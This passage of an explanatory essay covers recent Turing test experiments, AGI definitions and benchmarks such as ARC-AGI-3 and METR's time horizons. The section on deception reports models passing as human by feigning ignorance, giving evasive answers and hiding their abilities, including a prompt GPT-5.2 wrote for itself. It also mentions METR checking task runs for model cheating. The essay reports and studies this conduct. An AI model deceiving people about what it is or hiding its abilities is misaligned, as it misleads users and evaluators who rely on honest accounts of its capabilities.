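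In the game with a machine, 36 of the 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an error rate of 3%. In the game between a man and a woman, only 16 of 37 were right, an error rate of 57%. GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed by Turing's criterion, which compares these two rates.

The same 57% baseline gives a rough idea of how the newer models would do. Interrogators were wrong about GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time, well above the baseline, and about LLaMa-3.1 with the persona 56% of the time, about level with it. With the minimal prompt, both models fall well short. The comparison is loose because the participants and conditions were different and the baseline comes from only 37 games.

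GPT-4-Turbo's poor result is more likely due to the model and its prompt than to the length of the games. It was an older model, and the prompt told it to write in formal language, nearly the opposite of the slang that worked for Jones and Bergen. Temtsin and colleagues attribute much of the result to game length, since only 4 of their 74 games ended within five minutes, but they also found that longer games did not make interrogators more accurate.

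Later tests also suggest that extra time makes little difference. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 people and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games. LLaMa-3.1 again got 56%, and ELIZA fell to 17%.

The longest chats so far come from a test in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected GPT-5.2 to fail, because models see less Finnish than English in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. To address the question of who deserves credit, the researchers asked the model to write its own prompt and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's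 answers.

The judges' beliefs about AI misled them. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right in only 2. But the sample is small. Of the 33 judges who made up their minds, 52% were right, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so Finnish judges in general might be right two-thirds of the time.

Researchers have tried several other formats:

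- In the online game *Human or Not?*, more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a single partner. They were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot, as Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*. In their own version, 17 people and 19 language models chatted in groups of four and then all tried to pick out the humans. People still sometimes took the models for humans.
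- In a spoken version, *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged 73% of dialogues correctly. Turing had excluded the voice from his game, and it may still give machines away.
- Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had a system imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues had up to ten minutes to find the real one. They picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When a friend did the impersonating and the system stood in for the real person, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance, but so few rounds could have revealed only a large difference.

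Nobody has yet tested whether expert judges would do much better. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. In their data, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at telling the machines from humans.

### Differences that human judges miss

A machine can pass the Turing test because its writing is the same as a person's, or because its writing is different and the judges do not notice. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. People and GPT-5 wrote answers to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. Other people, and GPT-5 itself, then compared one human answer with one GPT-5 answer and had to say which was which.

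A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation told the human and machine answers apart about 92% of the time, so the writing still differed. People did only somewhat better than chance. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.27 when asked to find the human answer and 0.77 when asked to find the machine's, while GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. These were single written answers, whereas an interrogator in a live chat can ask follow-up questions when suspicious.

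Transcripts of live chats show the same thing. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiments. The commercial detector GPTZero identified the human 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 78%, compared with 55% for people. The persona prompt fooled Claude too, reducing its accuracy from 96% to 59%. Personas hardly affected GPTZero, but it did poorly on ELIZA, which does not write like a language model.

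Passing the Turing test means that ordinary people cannot tell the machine from a person. This is a weaker result than producing the same text as a person, but the remaining differences are weak evidence about intelligence. For example, a lack of typing errors can show that the writer is a machine, but not that it thinks any worse than a person.

### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

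Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that a machine could not make up for the lack of it by reading. The results so far go against him, at least for short chats. Jones and Bergen think that questions about human experience fail to expose a machine because its training text is full of descriptions of that experience. Kapor may be right about less common experiences. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

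The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) gives in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much more demanding than those of any experiment above. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

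1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The ranking condition is difficult even for a perfect imitator. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet it only 56% of the time (9 in 16). A real person in the computer's place would have the same chance of failing. The rules require at least three trials in each session but do not specify how many the computer must win.

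Either side may call for a session before 2029 if it raises the money. Kurzweil did not claim victory after the Goostman announcement. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet is still open. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that an AI will pass the test under these rules before 2030 at 85% (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). Two hours with a carefully chosen judge is a much better test than five minutes of small talk, because the judge has time to teach the machine something new and see whether it can use it.

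### Searle and Block on understanding

Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a machine that won the bet would not necessarily understand what it said. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. When people outside pass in questions written in Chinese, he looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes out the ones the rulebook prescribes. The rulebook is good enough that his answers read like a native speaker's, and he would pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding, because a computer also handles symbols only by their form.

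The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. His critics say this assumes his conclusion, because someone who carries out a process need not be aware of everything the process achieves.

The example also relies on our picturing a man with a book. The version of LLaMa-3.1 that passed the test has 405 billion adjustable numbers and needs about 810 billion steps of arithmetic to produce each word or piece of a word. At one step a second, Searle would need about 26,000 years for each one. He could say that speed makes no difference in principle, and he may be right, but our intuitions about such a process are a poor guide to whether it involves understanding.

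Searle did not deny that a program might behave exactly as a person does. Even if his argument is sound, a machine without understanding could match people across the range of mental tasks, and it would affect jobs and research in the same way as a machine that had understanding.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is the source of the look-up table that Maudlin uses against Chen and colleagues. In Block's version, programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches everything said so far and types its next line. Block thought such a machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, since the programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

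A pass can still be evidence of intelligence, but it is weaker evidence the more easily a system could pass without much intelligence. ELIZA, which follows a few rules, won 23% of five-minute games, so a single short win proves almost nothing. A machine that relies on stored replies is much less likely to get through two hours of unexpected questions.

### Deception and human culture

Another criticism is that the test rewards machines for pretending. In Turing's own sample dialogue, a player asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explained that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. He also conceded that the game might be unfair to machines, because a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, but he thought this would not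 matter once a machine could play well.

Today's models must hide more of their abilities to pass as human than earlier models did. In Jones and Bergen's games, not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. The prompt that GPT-5.2 wrote for the Finnish test included advice to forget details, give evasive answers and avoid understanding things too quickly. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models the test is "a game about lying". A model that can prove a famous theorem must hide that ability to pass, so the test cannot measure any ability above the human range. Failing the test also doesn't show that a machine is less capable than a person.

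The psychologist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the test detects only intelligence that resembles ours, shaped by human bodies and culture. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there propose that a machine can fly if nobody watching on radar can tell it from a seagull. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats would all fail, because the philosophers' test detects only flight that resembles a seagull's.

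French also described questions that he thought would expose any machine that had not experienced the world as people do. An interrogator might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. People's answers depend on many associations that they never learned as facts. The interrogator would put the same questions to a sample of people beforehand to learn how a typical person answers.

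His prediction now looks doubtful, since text evidently carries many of those associations, though the interrogators in these experiments did not use his method. But his view of what the test measures has held up well. Jones and Bergen call it a test of humanlikeness. Segersven and Henttonen treat it as a test of membership in a particular culture. They cite earlier research in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, which was no sign that they were less intelligent.

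### Behaviour as evidence of other minds

Turing defended the test mainly by replying to Jefferson that nobody can be certain other people think either. He observed that we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and saw no good reason to refuse a machine the same courtesy if it answered equally well.

The defence is strong against anyone who demands direct proof of a machine's inner life. But we have more evidence of other people's inner lives than their behaviour. They have brains like ours, and they learned to talk about pain and surprise in much the same way we did, whereas a language model learned from text that people had written.

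None of this matters much for deciding whether machines can do what people do, because that question is about behaviour itself. But the Turing test covers too little of that behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can find a fault in a program or run a project for a month will learn more by giving it that work than by making small talk with it.

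## How to judge a machine that beats people at some tasks and fails at others

Claude helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, yet leading models still misread pictures that people understand at a glance. Whether such a machine has reached human level depends partly on what it can do and partly on the standard, and anyone who sets a standard has to make at least five choices:

- Which people must the machine match? An average adult, an educated adult, an expert and the best person in the world set very different bars. Most adults cannot translate a contract or prove a theorem.
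- Which tasks count? Some standards cover only mental work, while others include nursing and plumbing.
- How reliably must it succeed? The software tasks that a model completes half the time are much longer than those it completes 80% of the time.
- What tools and help may it use? A person without a notebook or calculator also does worse at many jobs.
- How do strengths and weaknesses combine? A decathlete can make up for a poor javelin throw by running fast, because the points add up. A learner driver who parks perfectly but drives through a red light fails.

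People who agree on every test result can still make these choices differently, and so disagree about whether AI has reached human level.

### Ten cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed standard. Its 33 signatories include Marcus and Schmidt, who disagreed sharply about AI's future in mathematics. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its measurements on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory.

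Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory and score each out of 10, so a system that reaches the adult standard in all ten gets 100%.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
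| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
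| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score more than doubled in two and a half years, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Neither model could retain new information from one day to the next unless other software supplied it again.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as putting a whole program's code into the model's input, or having the model search a database for facts it gets wrong from memory. They argue that these workarounds give a false impression of general ability and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. The claim about long tasks has weakened, since OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for more than three days and solved it. Whether the impression is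 false depends on what one wants to measure. Someone who studies minds has a reason to forbid notes, but an employer doesn't care whether a good worker remembers the details or looks them up in a notebook.

The scoring also penalizes weaknesses without rewarding exceptional strengths. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there. A model still loses points if it cannot repeat a rhythm. This suits a comparison between a machine and one educated adult, but a score of 100% requires proficiency in all ten domains, which many educated adults lack. A blind professor would lose most of the points for vision, yet nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence.

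Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and that their example tasks suit English speakers. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also does not state whether a machine qualifies if it does the tasks only when someone prompts it.

The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the scores still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are older models. GPT-5 got no credit for adapting to unstated rules, which is part of on-the-spot reasoning. Models of late 2026 would probably do better at such reasoning, because some now learn unfamiliar games efficiently. Their memory score would depend on whether the grader accepted notes kept by a harness.

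### Averages and weak spots

A single total can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) keeps the single number but combines the scores differently.

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean adds the scores and divides by ten:

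(9 × 1 + 0)/10 = 0.9, or 90%

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

(1⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0, or 0%

Both belong to a family called generalised means. If s1 to s10 are the domain scores, each between 0 and 1, then

M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + … + s10^p)/10)^(1/p)

When p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On the same data, this lowers GPT-5's score from an arithmetic mean of 57% (58% in Fourati's version) to about 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

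The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. Fourati considers an imaginary model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage instead of zero. The arithmetic mean rises by 3 percentage points, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to roughly 55%.

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than zero because Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million to keep the formula from breaking down. The same replacement makes the geometric mean about 25% in the worked example above. One in a million is an arbitrary choice. If the lowest possible score were 1%, the full measure would give GPT-5 about 36% instead of 24% for the same abilities.

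Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to the score of about 18% that GPT-5's best version got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak support because the 24% and 18% figures measure different things, so they could be close by coincidence, and because the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 has since reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The measure also ranks some systems oddly. By Fourati's formula, a system that is perfect in nine domains and scores zero in the tenth gets about 38%, while one that scores 40% in all ten gets 40% and ranks higher. Most people with a job to fill would prefer the first system if a colleague or another program could cover its weakness. They might prefer the second if every task needed the missing ability. The right choice between an average and a stricter mean therefore depends on whether anything can stand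 in for the missing ability, so no single formula suits every use.

### Levels of performance and paid work

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, grades how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do, rather than setting a single threshold. It compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a translation program is measured against people who know both languages.

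- An emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person.
- A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult.
- An expert system reaches the 90th percentile.
- A virtuoso system reaches the 99th percentile.
- A superhuman system beats everyone.

A program such as AlphaGo can be a virtuoso at one task without being general. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as general but only "emerging." A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so it can still fall short on some. But there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks, so two people could give the same model different levels if their lists differ.

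OpenAI's charter judges machines by whether they outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A system must handle a wide range of paid work without much supervision, but it doesn't need to think as people do. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or money paid in wages. Whether physical work counts also makes a large difference, because a model that only operates a computer cannot clean a hospital.

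When OpenAI released Astra, it did not publish a result on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks, according to EconoTimes (2026). Brockman therefore spoke of an AGI era without the score that comes closest to measuring AGI as OpenAI defines it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure, because the iPhone has earned billions of dollars and is not intelligent.

The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed a similar standard in 2005, the employment test, which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. It improves on a yes-or-no definition by giving partial credit, and "acceptably" is closer to what an employer requires of a person than "better than humans" is.

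The fraction of jobs that machines can do could also rise without any one machine becoming more general. Engineers could in principle build a separate machine for every job, and together the machines would pass the test. Nilsson recognized this problem and argued for building one system that people could teach to do any job, much as they train a new employee. By his standard, how a machine acquires a skill matters as well as whether it has it.

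### Learning unfamiliar games

For Chollet, how a machine comes to have a skill is the whole point. In 2019 he proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its technical weights, the idea is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising/(prior knowledge + experience)]

A system that reaches a given skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent. Chen and colleagues disagree because they do not think slow learning counts against a system.

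The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, turns his idea into benchmarks. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games on a grid. A player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so solving a game by blind trial and error earns a low score.

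People had solved every game in ARC-AGI-3, but the best early score by a model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to R&D World. Newer models scored lower that spring, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The first large gains came over the summer.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
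| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September results for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports the later result of 100%, and Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

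#### What the gap between the two scores measures

The two columns show the same model with different harnesses. The standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. OpenAI's adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarises long conversations to fit in the model's input. The gap of 37 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra therefore mostly measures how much better memory helps.

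OpenAI had already found this with an earlier model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes on them but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

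Even without extended reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result without it, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This is further evidence that memory explains the gap. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 without the adapter.

Other developers have found similar gains. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The leaderboard uses a different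 set of games from the one Astra played, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a weaker model can evidently do well when it keeps good notes.

The right score depends on the comparison. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because each gets the same help. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI adds that its products use the adapter's settings by default. But it is misleading to compare one model's score with the adapter to another's on the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%.

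The comparison also depends on which people set the baseline. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored about 48%, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and R&D World reports that it averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. However, the score counts only actions. People remain far more efficient in energy cost, since ARC Prize calculates that the electricity a human brain uses for one game would cost about $0.00067.

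#### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove that AGI had arrived, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI in September. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and ARC-AGI-3 tests one narrow kind. The games have fixed rules, actions that always have the same effect, and a definite goal to find, none of which a person has when starting a business or looking after a sick relative.

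The benchmarks are meant to expose what ARC Prize calls the "residual gap" between AI and people. If ordinary people can do a set of puzzles and no model can, the gap is real. When models can do them too, that gap has closed, but there may be others that nobody has built a test for. ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended invention and self-improvement.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agrees with ARC Prize. He finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra wrote out the rules of each game in a compact symbolic shorthand, since he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But he suspects Astra will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

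The result still supports the view that AI is close to human level. In 2019 Chollet asked for tests that control for prior knowledge and practice, and ARC-AGI-3 is one of the most careful attempts to build one. Six months after its launch, a model was learning new games in fewer moves than most people. This makes it hard to maintain that language models can only repeat what they saw in training.

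### Easy questions and reliability

Most benchmarks test whether a model can answer hard questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, instead has 544 questions that are easy for people and tests whether models get them right every time. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how badly it can fail.

The difference between these two kinds of score can be enormous. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts is right is

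1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

while the chance that all five are right is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Researchers call the first measure pass@5 and the second pass^5. A mathematician who can check the answers needs only one good attempt, so pass@5 is the measure that matters. Someone who relies on a model every day to read the dose on a medicine bottle needs it to be right every time, so they should look at pass^5.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, probably because it doesn't correct a misread image.

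These results probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. People also make careless mistakes, so a fair comparison would use their scores over repeated attempts instead of assuming they are always right. Even so, the weakness with images probably isn't limited to this exam. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, on tasks such as reading text and tracking objects.

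A model that correctly answers 97% of the questions most people find trivial may not be far below human level, but its errors are hard to predict. When a child can do calculus, we safely assume the child can also count the people in a photograph. A model that can do calculus may still miscount them, so its users have to learn separately where it fails.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus and Brundage took another approach and wrote down the feats that would persuade them. At the end of 2024 they bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, with Brundage betting that it could:

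1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or invented events.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
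6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human involvement.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human involvement.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

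The tasks vary widely in difficulty. An ordinary person can follow a film, but hardly anyone writes a prize-winning novel, and nobody does all of the last four. Almost no one could do eight of the ten. A machine that fails the list may therefore still be at human level, and one that passes would be far above it in some respects.

One advantage of the list is that Marcus and Brundage fixed it in advance. It also allows for an uneven profile, because a system could fail at both novels and screenplays and still pass. By late 2026 the evidence was strongest for the fourth and tenth tasks, since Astra learns new games quickly and translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. The ninth is more debatable, because a different OpenAI model found that proof and it is unclear how much of the idea was the model's own. Judges may disagree about quality on tasks such as the seventh.

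### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the main tests that researchers have proposed over the years, including this list. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. The proposals vary a great deal in what they require:

- In the Lovelace test, a machine has to create something that its own designers cannot explain from how they built it.
- In the Piaget-MacGyver room, it has to solve whatever problems people can devise with the objects in a room.
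- In the coffee test, which comes from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee.
- The robot student test has a machine take university courses alongside people and earn a degree.
- The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, places agents in automatically generated environments and works for agents of any speed or level of intelligence.

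For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers consider important. The society also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof.

Some of these tests may also rest on the mistaken assumption that a skill that goes with general intelligence in people will do so in machines. A person who can make coffee in a strange kitchen can usually do many other things too. But a robot might learn to make coffee in any house without being able to hold a conversation, just as Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Language models can explain how to make coffee but cannot physically make it. Passing several different tests is better evidence of general intelligence than passing any one of them, because a system with a narrow skill is unlikely to pass them all.

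### Whether "human-level" is a coherent target

There are so many rival standards that some people conclude general intelligence makes no sense as a target. LeCun argues that it does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, people think their intelligence is general only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to think about.

He supported this in December 2025 with a calculation about vision. Treat the signal from the eye as a row of n on-off values, and a visual task as a rule that answers yes or no to each possible signal. There are 2ⁿ signals and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) rules. With only three values, that is 8 signals and 256 rules. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which gives

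2^1,000,000 ≈ 10^301,030

possible signals, and 2 raised to that power is the number of possible rules. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If 32 bits describe each one, the brain has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings. So it can carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of all visual tasks.

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those rules are random noise that nobody has any reason to learn. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. When people call human intelligence general, they usually mean something like a person's ability to learn chess, law, cookery and astronomy. LeCun's argument is also not an objection to human-level AI, which only has to match people at what people can do. He expects machines to do that eventually.

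Altman objects to the word more than the idea. Shortly before Astra's release, he called AGI an extremely vaguely defined term, according to the Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. The standards above show that the term is vague, but it is also convenient for a company to stop defining a goal just as outsiders begin to ask whether the company has reached it.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, has answered this kind of objection by arguing that a vague border matters only once you are near it. Nobody can say exactly where a mountain begins, but a walker in the middle of a plain knows they are not on it. In 2019, the best language models lost track of a story after a few paragraphs, and they fell short of human level by every serious definition.

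By the end of 2026, the definitions no longer give the same answer. Astra learns new games in fewer moves than the median tester, so it meets ARC Prize's standard in that one area. Models of its kind very likely meet Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires breadth and competence. They do not meet Nilsson's, because no machine can yet do most of the jobs that people do with their hands. Irving's reply was a good reason to ignore the vagueness in 2019, but now that the definitions disagree, the same reasoning implies that the vagueness matters.

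Evaluators can often judge an AI without deciding whether it is human-level. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that would matter a great deal and could arrive before or after AGI. One could design a virus capable of starting a pandemic, another could carry out all of AI research without people, and a third could do almost every job, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people can. A government that wants to prepare for any of these can test for it directly.

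## Whether measured ability is still growing exponentially

The growth and plateau views make opposite predictions about doubling times. Percentage scores cannot test these predictions because they stop at 100, so researchers look for measures with no maximum. The most debated is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

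METR published the five-step method in March 2025 and keeps an up-to-date account of it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. METR collects tasks that have clear instructions and that a program can score. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
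3. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the task's length.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the model's time horizon.

If t is the length of a task, h the time horizon and β the steepness of the curve, then

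P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t = h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 1/2, whatever β is. This logistic curve describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, so its S-shape does not imply that progress over the years will flatten.

GPT-5, from August 2025, is an older model, but both its 50% and its 80% time horizons are public. METR first put the 50% figure at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The 80% figure was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine β:

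(25/137)^β = 1/4, so β = ln 4/ln 5.48 ≈ 0.81

The rest of the curve follows.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

For GPT-5, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the time horizon 5.5 times shorter. At 99%, the same curve gives about 30 seconds. METR does not report a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. It has found that the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring higher reliability delays reaching a given time horizon but does not change the trend. If both double every 3.6 months, a 5.5-fold gap is a delay of about nine months.

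The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model cannot reach a 1,000-hour time horizon by solving a thousand one-hour problems, because METR counts only work that does not divide easily into independent pieces.

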